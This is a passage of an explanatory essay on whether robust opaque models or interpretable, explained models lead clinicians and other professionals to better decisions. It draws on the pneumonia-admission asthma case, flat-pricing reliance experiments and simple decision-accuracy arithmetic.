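# Robust models or explained models: which leads people to better decisions in diagnosis, treatment and early intervention

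## What is being compared, and for which decisions

Hospitals, employment offices and schools give their staff predictions that statistical models compute from records, scans or test results. A physician sees the probability that a patient has a disease, or a counsellor sees a pupil's risk of dropping out, and then decides what to do. Some models are simple enough for these professionals to read, or come with an explanation of each output. Others give only a label or a probability. Since the mid-2010s, researchers and ethicists have disputed which kind professionals ought to have when the model that predicts better is harder to understand. Much of the dispute depends on which model leads people to better decisions, and experiments can establish that.

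An emergency physician, for example, must decide whether a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung. Her hospital can buy one of two tools. The first has stayed accurate at every hospital that tried it, but gives a probability without reasons. The second lists the findings that raised or lowered the probability, and she can follow the sum, but its accuracy has dropped at hospitals whose patients or scanners differ from those it was developed on. Which tool leads to more correct decisions depends on how often each is right and on what she does when it is right and when it is wrong.

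Developers face this choice. *Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation* compares two models for predicting a change in the heart's electrical rhythm that some medicines cause. A deep-learning model was significantly more accurate than a readable model that sorted patients into clusters, one of which held the critically ill. The researchers then asked how a treating clinician could challenge the deep-learning model's prediction for a particular patient, and what anyone could change in the model if its accuracy fell as the data shifted. The second question is about robustness, and it suggests that people may find it easier to repair a model they can read.

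### Terms

An *explained model* presents its output to the user with an account of why it produced that output. An *inherently interpretable model* is its own account, because a person can follow it from input to output. Examples are a short list of rules, a score that adds up points for each finding, and a sum of curves with one curve per variable. A *post hoc explanation* is an account that a separate procedure produces afterwards, for a model that nobody can read directly. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the output, and a feature list ranks the inputs by influence, perhaps with a fast pulse and recent surgery at the top. Some systems retrieve similar earlier cases, and language models can write a rationale in prose.

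A points score shows its actual calculation, whereas a post hoc explanation can misdescribe how a model reached its output. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) note in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that such explanations only approximate what the model computes, so a clinician may not know how close the approximation is. They add that if a physician disagrees with a model's output on a breast scan, highlighting the features that influenced the output gives the physician little reason to accept it.

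Confidence scores are a borderline case, but they belong with the prediction because they indicate how far to trust an output without giving any reason for it. The ten intensive care and emergency medicine clinicians whom Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (2019) did regard a certainty score as a sort of explanation. In an experiment's *prediction-only condition*, users see the output, and perhaps the confidence score, with no explanation.

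*Robustness* is how well a model's accuracy holds up when patients, sites, equipment, time or practice differ from the training data. Models that are equally accurate on their developers' own test records can differ in robustness. For example, two models can each be right 90% of the time at the hospital that built them, and then score 90% and 84% in another city. A common cause of such drops is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. If the sickest patients at one hospital all go through the same scanner, a model can learn to detect the scanner's marks on the image instead of the disease. Many institutions lack the data or staff to build their own models, so they use models built elsewhere. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, observe that developers usually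 build such systems for a different population, task or environment from the one in which they are eventually used, so buyers cannot rely on the vendor's performance figures.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines *over-reliance* as following the model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* as rejecting it when it is right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to define the terms over a series of decisions, so that a person over-relies by accepting a larger share of outputs than the share that is correct. In their example, a model is right in seven cases out of ten and a person accepts seven of its ten outputs, so by their definition she neither over-relies nor under-relies. But if the three outputs she rejects are all correct, she decides only four cases correctly. Defining the terms case by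 case is therefore more useful for studying *decision quality*, which is how good the final decision is, judged by its correctness or its consequences.

### One model shown two ways, or two different models

Most experiments on explanations use a *same-model comparison*, in which one group of participants sees only a model's outputs and another sees the same outputs for the same cases with an explanation added. Because the model and its errors are identical in both groups and participants are randomly assigned, researchers can attribute any difference in decisions to the explanation.

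The physician's choice calls for a *two-model comparison*, because her two tools differ in their explanations, in how many patients they get wrong, and in which patients they get wrong. Experiments that vary both the model and its presentation are less common. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) did so and found that a simpler, more transparent model did not lead to better decisions than a complex, opaque one.

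A same-model result is still relevant to the two-model question, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let A be the model's accuracy at the place where people use it. Let p be the chance that the person decides correctly when the model is right, and q the chance that she decides correctly when it is wrong. Then

decision accuracy = A·p + (1 − A)·q.

For a yes-or-no decision, under-reliance is 1 − p and over-reliance is 1 − q. Schoeffer and colleagues give the same identity in other symbols, as the share of all cases in which the person accepts a correct output plus the share in which she overrides a wrong one.

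Suppose the unexplained tool has an accuracy of 0.90, and the physician decides correctly in 92% of cases where the tool is right and 30% where it is wrong. Her decision accuracy is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.858. The explained tool has an accuracy of 0.84. All numbers here and in the table are invented.

| Tool | A | p | q | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.858 |
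| Explained, with no effect on the physician | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.821 |
| Explained, catching more errors | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.858 |
| Explained, winning more acceptance when right | 0.84 | 0.964 | 0.30 | 0.858 |

If the explanation helps only by exposing errors, it has to raise q from 0.30 to about 0.53 for the two tools to tie, which means she would have to catch more than five wrong outputs in ten instead of three. The increase has to be this large because q affects only the 16% of cases in which the explained tool errs. Raising p by about four and a half points would have the same effect, since p applies to the other 84%.

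This second route is a weaker argument for explanations than it looks. If the physician's trouble is that she rejects too much good advice, the hospital could also ask her to follow the robust tool every time, which would give her an accuracy of 0.90. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen made this point with a starker case in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013, but written in the late 1980s). A decision maker who is right 60% of the time unaided receives an aid that is right 70% of the time. She accepts half its advice, whether it is right or wrong, and when she rejects advice she has little time left and is right only 40% of the time. Her accuracy with the aid is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55, worse than either of them alone. If she instead accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, her accuracy rises to 0.66, still below the aid's 0.70. They concluded that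 someone who cannot tell good advice from bad does better to accept it routinely, or to ignore it routinely, than to weigh it. Their example also shows that when there are more than two possible answers or time is short, q has two parts, rejecting the wrong output and then finding the right answer.

A same-model experiment therefore estimates how much a given explanation changes p and q. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while overriding of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. If the physician's p and q changed by the same number of points, the explained tool would reach 0.857, almost as high as its rival, although she would be no better at spotting its mistakes. Total accuracy alone would not show which rate had changed. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted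 Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), preliminary results put accuracy between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions, even though participants seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations when given an explanation.

Carrying p and q over from one model to another is risky, however, because they depend on which errors the model makes. A fragile model at a new hospital might fail in ways that any physician would notice, or it might fail where she is weakest, and an experiment with a different model cannot show which. Lehner and colleagues analyzed a version of this problem in which the aid is right whenever the unaided user would be, so she can never correct it. They found that this overlap lowered joint accuracy, though only slightly. The problem is especially relevant to interpretable models, because a rule list that follows clinical custom may share the clinicians'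 blind spots. Earlier experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues review also suggest that people soon over-rely on a highly reliable aid and under-rely on a less reliable one, so the physician's p might well be lower with the explained tool than the 0.92 in the table.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that the physician never looks at the unexplained tool. Hatherley and colleagues emphasize this possibility. London has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and they reply that accuracy doesn't help patients if clinicians avoid the system, and that people reject algorithms more readily when they find them opaque. They also cite Rudin, who denies that interpretable models need be less accurate. Their argument about uptake is sound, but its force depends on the numbers. Suppose the physician is right for 80% of patients unaided and ignores the unexplained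 tool for half of them, chosen more or less at random. Her accuracy falls from 0.858 to 0.829, which is still above the 0.821 she would get from an explained tool that left p and q unchanged. She would have to ignore the unexplained tool more often than this for disuse alone to reverse the order.

### When errors differ in cost

Decision accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but medical mistakes are seldom equally harmful. Per 1,000 patients, the physician makes 142 wrong decisions with the unexplained tool in the table and 179 with the explained tool that has no effect on p or q. Suppose 60 of the 142 are missed clots, compared with 40 of the 179, and the rest are needless treatments. If a missed clot does ten times the harm of a needless treatment, the unexplained tool leads to 682 units of harm and the explained tool to 539, so the less accurate tool is the better choice. If the missed-clot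 counts were swapped, the explained tool's disadvantage would be larger than the accuracy figures suggest.

A more accurate prediction improves a treatment decision only if it moves the patient's probability of disease across the threshold above which a clinician should treat. *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It* (Sengupta and Panda, 2026) restates a classic result in medical decision theory, that this threshold depends on the relative harms and benefits of treating. If the benefit of treating someone who has the disease is ten times the harm of treating someone who doesn't, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A more accurate model might correct a patient's probability from 20% to 35%, but the patient should be treated either way.

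Checking an output also takes time. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, account for this when training the model. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and a user who works the case out for herself loses a further λ. If her own answer is right with probability a, she should accept the model's output whenever its confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the cut-off is 0.75. If β rises to 9, the cut-off rises to 0.95, so she should check more often when errors carry a larger penalty.

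Accuracy on the cases she will check anyway is therefore worth little to the team, and a model may do better to give up some of it to be right, and confident, on the cases she will accept. On one dataset constructed to show the effect, a simple linear model trained this way lost more than 16 points of accuracy but raised the payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. On hospital mortality records, the same training lowered the payoff from 0.800 to 0.765. The study had no human subjects and represented the user as an equation with perfect accuracy. The work by Bansal and colleagues establishes that the most accurate model can be the wrong one to give a person, but neither model came with an explanation, so it offers no evidence that an explained model is the right one.

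### Diagnosis, treatment and early intervention

The chances p and q may also depend on the kind of decision the person is making, which is why the answer could differ between fields of use.

*Diagnosis* means deciding what condition is present now. The evidence is usually at hand, and an explanation can direct the user to it. If a heat map for a suspected lung clot highlights the patient's shoulder, the physician has reason to distrust the output, and q should rise. Explanations can therefore help in diagnosis, though perhaps less than this example suggests, because a physician with the scan in front of her can also check a bare prediction against it. Time also matters. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed thought similar past cases valuable for finding a diagnosis, but did not want them in the emergency department or intensive care, where they have no time to study them.

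*Treatment assignment* means deciding which action to take for a person, based on how outcomes would differ between the actions. Suppose one patient's risk of death is 40% without a drug and 38% with it, and another's is 20% without and 8% with. A model that predicts death accurately ranks the first patient higher for risk, though the second gains six times as much from the drug. An explanation of that prediction lists reasons why death is likely, and a clinician may easily mistake them for reasons to treat. Treatment decisions are also harder to check, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other option. A robust model in this setting has to remain reliable when clinical practice changes, since its training records reflect how clinicians treated patients in the past and the patterns in them can disappear.

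*Early intervention* means deciding whom to help before a predicted bad outcome occurs, usually with limited capacity. Staff cannot check the prediction when they act, because the event has not happened yet. If a school helps a pupil who was predicted to drop out and the pupil stays, staff still cannot tell whether the help worked or the warning was false. The task often comes down to ranking. A school with 50 mentoring places for 1,000 pupils needs the right pupils at the top of the list, and errors further down matter little. Liu and colleagues describe this use of prediction to ration scarce help, and note that adding resources might serve the underlying goal better than ranking recipients more precisely. Early intervention seems to favour the robust model, because users who cannot verify an output have to depend on its being right. But there is also a reasonable case for the explained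 model. A bare risk score gives a counsellor no idea what to do, whereas a list of reasons that mentions absences or trouble at home at least suggests where to begin, provided that those reasons are causes and not mere correlates.

Published statements support parts of this argument. The closest support comes from *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety*, a review which holds that the need for interpretability differs between triage, monitoring and treatment planning. For triage, it calls for a small number of reliable reasons for prioritising a patient. For treatment planning, it calls for guidance on what to do when a patient is predicted not to respond, such as changing the dose or offering family work. On this view, the kind of explanation varies by task, but the review does not suggest that any of the three could do without one. *Predicting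 the future of neuroimaging predictive models in mental health* says that the balance between interpretation and prediction depends on the user's goals. It gives prediction priority in most real-world products, but adds that models built on brain scans still predict so modestly that an emphasis on interpretability may be warranted. Liu and colleagues distinguish predicting an outcome from choosing an intervention, but do not make the value of explanations depend on that distinction.

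The three-way claim is therefore a hypothesis. If it is right, explanations should raise q most in diagnosis, where users can compare them with evidence, and least in early intervention, where they cannot. If experiments on diagnosis find that explanations leave q unchanged, or lower it by making wrong outputs more persuasive, the hypothesis fails where it should be strongest. In treatment and early intervention, a decision can rest on an accurate prediction and still do the person no good, so counting correct decisions is not enough to test the hypothesis. The better measure there is what happened to the people the decisions concerned.

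## Deciding which pneumonia patients to admit

Doctors can admit a patient with pneumonia or send her home with antibiotics. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites an estimate that hospital care in the United States cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) notes that low-risk patients are also safer at home. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University therefore built models to identify patients whom doctors could safely send home. One model contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The team then decided not to use its neural networks on real patients. They were the most accurate models, but nobody could read them. Caruana and colleagues retold the episode in their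 2015 paper, and it became a standard argument for readable models.

### The original comparison

The main dataset covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died. The models included a rule learner, a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights, and logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each finding. For each model, the researchers counted the deaths among the patients it rated most likely to survive.

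When each of the eight models picked about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those patients had died. As the share picked varied from 10% to 60%, the error rates of any two models stayed within one percentage point. At each level, the lowest error rate came from the neural network, logistic regression, or a third model that divided patients into subgroups. The researchers estimated that they would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients to establish a difference between logistic regression and one of the other models.

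Caruana and colleagues report a clearer lead for the network on a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 14,199 records, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. On another dataset, apparently the 2,287 patients described in Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper, the network's AUC was 0.86 and logistic regression's was 0.77. The usual account, that the team gave up a large gain in accuracy to have a model it could read, fits the smaller dataset much better than the larger one.

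Neither measure shows how well a model would guide admission decisions. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner, which produced rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". When the researchers treated classing a survivor as high risk and classing a patient who died as low risk as equally bad errors, the rules were right for 89.9% of test patients. But they classed 98.9% of patients as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When the researchers counted a death in the low-risk group as 30 times worse than the opposite error, accuracy fell to 44.6%. That version classed 34.9% of patients as low risk, and only 15 of them, or 1%, died. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% in this group, so this version met their standard despite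 its lower accuracy.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The two papers from the 1990s do not include the asthma rule. The story comes from a later account by Caruana and colleagues, and Caruana was on the original team. They report that the rule reflected a true pattern in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. This explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how much it helped them.

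Such a pattern can mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and doctors put all 100 in intensive care and none of the others.

| Patients | Death rate without intensive care | Death rate with intensive care | Death rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 900 without asthma | 10% | 8% | 10% |

A model trained on these records learns to predict the death rates in the last column. Its forecasts are correct, because asthmatics do die half as often as other patients under current care. But a doctor allocating intensive care needs to know how much it lowers the risk of death. This is the difference between the first two columns, which is 20 percentage points for asthmatics and 2 for everyone else. If the hospital gave its 100 intensive care beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk, all the beds would go to patients without asthma. Deaths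 would rise from 95 to 113: 25 among the asthmatics, 8 among the patients in intensive care and 80 among the other patients without asthma.

The general relation is simple if patients within a group are alike. Let π be the share of the group that receives intensive care, d₁ the group's death rate with it and d₀ the death rate without it. The records then show a death rate of

r = π·d₁ + (1 − π)·d₀,

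while the benefit of intensive care is d₀ − d₁. A low r can mean that the patients are in little danger. It can also mean that they are in great danger and that doctors treat nearly all of them successfully. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help to tell these apart, because when π is 1 nobody observes d₀.

The team knew about this weakness in its data. Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both pointed out that the records covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random, since some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggested randomly choosing which doctors had the model instead, then comparing deaths, serious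 illness and the number of patients treated at home between the two groups.

The smaller dataset included people treated at home, but this did not solve the problem. The best neural network in the 2005 paper by Cooper and colleagues took as inputs only findings often available before admission. During training, it learned to predict the place of treatment as one of several extra outcomes, so it still forecast each patient's risk under the care such patients usually received.

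### A pattern that breaks when practice changes

The asthma pattern is also not robust, because it depends on a practice that using the model would change. In the invented hospital, the recorded death rate for asthmatics is 5% when all of them receive intensive care. If doctors follow the model and stop sending them there, the rate rises to 25%, five times the forecast, although neither the disease nor the patients have changed. The model's AUC falls from 0.53 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

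A real model with 46 inputs would lose much less on average, because it uses many other findings and asthmatics are a minority. That makes the problem harder to notice, since overall accuracy could remain respectable while the forecasts for asthmatics were badly wrong.

Testing the model at more hospitals before using it would probably not have revealed the fault either. The forecast is right wherever doctors send asthmatics to intensive care, and the original records already came from 23 states. The asthma variable is therefore an unusual shortcut, because it can stay accurate across hospitals and still fail as soon as doctors act on it.

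### Reading and editing the model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a readable model that they call a GA2M, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It computes

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of variables, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model has 46 single-variable terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. A reader can see where each curve raises or lowers the predicted risk. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, so the new model had learned the old pattern again.

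Removing the term takes only arithmetic. Log-odds of −2.2 correspond to a risk of 10%. If asthma contributes −0.5 (an invented value), the forecast for an otherwise average patient falls to about 6%, and setting the term to zero brings it back to 10%. But zero would still be too low if her risk without intensive care were 25%, as in the table above. The term would then have to be about +1.1, a value that can't be estimated from the records. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts could redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the repaired model would then be only as good as the experts' estimate.

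The curves also showed patterns that the team had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. That pattern would presumably disappear at a hospital that tests everyone.

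Predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, and reading the model does not show why. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement explains the first jump and a change in how doctors treat very old patients explains the second, but they cannot rule out an artefact. An expert who edits whatever looks odd might therefore remove real effects along with errors.

### What follows from the case

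According to Caruana and colleagues, the team assumed that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern, but they knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining it without the asthma variable. They decided against the network because they worried it had learned similar patterns that nobody had thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then have recommended sending them home. The team preferred logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but had a weight for it that anyone could find and change.

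London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, gives priority to accuracy. According to Hatherley and colleagues, he argues that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. On this reliabilist view, it is enough to show that a model is accurate.

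The pneumonia case puts a condition on what counts as establishing a model's accuracy, though it does not refute London. People learned that aspirin works from what happened to those who took it. A test on old records only checks forecasts under existing care, and a model with the asthma pattern passes that test. The trial that Cooper and colleagues proposed would be much closer to the evidence for aspirin, and might have exposed the problem without anyone reading the model. But it would have done so by sending some asthmatics home, unless their doctors overruled the advice. Reading the rules beforehand put nobody at risk, but the team could recognize the asthma rule as dangerous only because doctors already had the relevant causal knowledge, that asthma itself is dangerous.

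The team could instead have kept the network and added explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam object that current post hoc explanations give false reassurance. Hatherley and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation describes why a system reached an output, whereas a doctor needs to know whether the output is justified. Suppose the network's list of influential features for one patient included asthma as a reason for low risk. The list would describe the model accurately, but a doctor who mistook it for medical reasoning would be more confident in a bad recommendation.

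A doctor who knew better might take the same list as a warning. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' functional understanding of an opaque system and make clinicians more accurate when they work with it. The pneumonia project provides no data on whether doctors are more often warned or reassured.

A rough check of the network might have been enough for the developers. They could have switched the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" in each record and watched whether the predicted risk fell. With 46 variables, they could have tried this for every variable and even for all 1,035 pairs. Caruana and colleagues also analysed hospital readmissions with 3,956 variables, which form more than 7.8 million pairs, too many for anyone to go through the results. But a GA2M of that size is also hard to read. Theirs had more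 than 4,000 terms, and they illustrated it with the six most important terms for each of three patients. Even the rule sets of the 1990s contained between 90 and 427 rules, so someone had to notice the one about asthma. A readable model with a few dozen terms has a real advantage over a network that developers probe from outside, but that advantage shrinks as the number of terms grows.

Hatherley and colleagues go further and claim that a less accurate but interpretable system may sometimes be better for patients' health. They stress that a more accurate diagnosis does not by itself mean a better outcome. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious regions, and did not need it to be very accurate. The edited pneumonia model is a better example of their claim. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, so raising their predicted risk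 should make the model less accurate on those records, yet it makes the model safer to use for admissions.

However, the people who inspected these models were researchers and clinical experts preparing a tool. Caruana and colleagues do not report any decisions that doctors made with a readable model or a neural network. Their account is good evidence for having experts inspect a model before anyone uses it, but it is not good evidence for showing doctors an explanation for each patient.

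### Whether readable models are less accurate

All these arguments matter less if a readable model can be as accurate as any other. Rudin, who maintains that it can, concludes that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The American defence research agency DARPA took the opposite view when it announced its programme on explainable AI in 2016, claiming an inherent tension between performance and explainability. Caruana and colleagues compared five models on two clinical tasks, with these AUCs:

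| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model without pairs | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and boosted trees each combine more decision trees than a person can follow. The GA2M did better than both on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission, where almost 196,000 patients were available for training. The comparison did not include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, reports that the new model was as accurate on the pneumonia data as the best neural networks from the 1990s. These results come from researchers who helped develop the method, and both tasks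 use tables of named clinical variables, which suit the method.

Logistic regression did worst on readmission and on pneumonia. Part of its deficit came from how its inputs were prepared rather than from its readability. In the 1990s, medical experts had cut continuous variables such as age into ranges so that logistic regression could use them. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression on the pneumonia data. When a readable model does worse than an opaque one, a better readable model can therefore close the gap.

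Some clinical studies, including the one on drug-induced QT prolongation, have found that readable models predict less accurately. But the readable model in that study sorted patients into clusters, which is a coarse way to predict, and a points score or an additive model might have done better. On the smaller pneumonia dataset, Cooper and colleagues compared eleven models using 686 test patients, of whom 79 died, suffered a severe complication or needed intensive care for a failing heart or lungs. The best model averaged the predictions of ten neural networks and was significantly better than some of the others, but not all. Their logistic regression used 102 variables, so a doctor would have struggled to follow that as well. Cooper and colleagues concluded in 2005 that even a small improvement in prediction is likely to bring large benefits for a disease as common and costly as pneumonia,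 and that developers should seek the highest performance they can get. They were members of the same project whose neural networks Caruana and colleagues describe as too risky to use.

Additive models had matched the accuracy of earlier methods, but newer methods may be more accurate. Foundation models for tabular data train on many tables and then adapt to a new one, such as a hospital's patient records. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) cites a study in *Nature* in which one such model, TabPFN v2, outperformed all previous methods on datasets of up to 10,000 records. The 9,847 patients in the pneumonia training set would just fit within that limit, and a later version handles up to a million rows. The paper ranks foundation models on six criteria, including how well they generalize to new datasets and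 how interpretable their predictions are to clinicians. It weights the criteria differently for iron deficiency screening and heart failure prediction, so the two rankings differ. Because the paper's ranking compares foundation models only with one another, a hospital cannot use it to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an additive model instead.

A higher AUC would also not make a foundation model safer for deciding whom to admit. If the model learned from the same pneumonia records, its more accurate predictions would reproduce the low death rate of asthmatics at least as closely as the old rule did.

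## Pricing flats with a visible or a hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, first posted in 2018, reports four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and four colleagues at Microsoft Research. Unlike the pneumonia researchers, they recorded the decisions people made with a model's help, though in a much simpler task. They asked 3,800 lay people in the United States to estimate the selling prices of flats. Some participants could see how the model worked and others could not.

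### Two versions of a model

The flats were on the Upper West Side of New York. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other kept those two weights and added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both versions accounted for 82% of the variance in prices.

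In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Four groups had the two-feature or eight-feature version of the model, with visible or hidden weights, and the fifth had no model. Everyone could see all eight features of each flat. After rounding, the two versions made the same prediction for all but one of the test flats, so the experiment is close to a same-model comparison, although the versions use different numbers of inputs. It can show whether simplicity and visibility help when accuracy is equal, but not whether they make up for lower accuracy.

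Participants practised on ten flats and learned the true price of each. For twelve further flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The researchers measured three things:

- simulation error, the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess of it;
- deviation, the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate;
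- prediction error, the gap between the true price and the participant's own estimate.

On the first ten flats, it was better for participants to stay close to the model's predictions, because the model was more accurate than they were. The last two flats had unusual layouts. One was a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one-bedroom flat with three. The model priced both far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so a good estimate had to be much lower than the model's prediction.

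Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed it no more closely than participants with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. The researchers had recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one. All four groups with a model estimated the prices of ordinary flats better than the group without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

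On the three-bathroom flat, participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction than those who could not. On the two-bathroom flat, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the prediction, but participants who saw the weights gave estimates further from the true price. People without any model came closest to the true price of that flat. Showing the weights therefore worsened over-reliance when the model made a large mistake, and did not measurably reduce under-reliance elsewhere.

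The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, and the results were similar. The group that saw all eight weights did worst at simulating the model, deviated most from its good predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary flats. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but it appeared in both experiments.

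### Information overload

The third experiment changed the order of events. A thousand new participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated each person's weight of advice,

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway towards the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also did not change when the researchers labelled the hidden model's predictions as a human expert's. But this time, participants who saw the model's coefficients corrected its predictions for the unusual flats about as well as everyone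 else.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the change, information overload and anchoring. A participant busy with a display of weights may not notice that a one-bedroom flat has three bathrooms, but one who has already priced the flat has had to look at its details. Anchoring is the pull of a number a person has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimates with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who understood the model had guessed that it would overprice the flat, as it did, while those who could not see the weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

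The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. For half the participants, a red message on the unusual flats pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with visible weights again corrected the model less than people with hidden weights, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation. The message led people to correct the model more, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant.

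This result fits information overload but does not establish it. The display had only two features, so there was little to take in. Participants might also have noticed the extra bathrooms but accepted the price because they could see how the model arrived at it. Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered that people might follow a model more readily if they understood it. A warning about the layout would help under either explanation.

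The researchers suggest using a second model to flag unusual cases, having users make their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. They also point out that they could construct the unusual flats so easily because they had seen the model's large weight on bathrooms. As in the pneumonia project, reading the model helped people find its faults, but it did not help people price flats.

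However, the participants were not estate agents and received a fixed payment regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to study the model's weights. Users of the two-feature version could also see six features that it ignored, which may have made it seem crude. A clinician with expertise and a patient to treat might make better use of a visible model.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

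If a pricing model's weights do not help people catch its mistakes, a different kind of explanation might. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system states whether a path leads from the entrance of a maze to its exit. Without an explanation, the user must trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the system highlights a path, she can trace it quickly, and she has to search for a path herself only if the highlighted one runs into a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of computer science problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but are quick to check.

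The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose solving a problem takes time s, checking an explanation takes time v, and the system is right with probability A. A user who checks every answer and solves only the problems that fail the check spends on average

v + (1 − A)·s.

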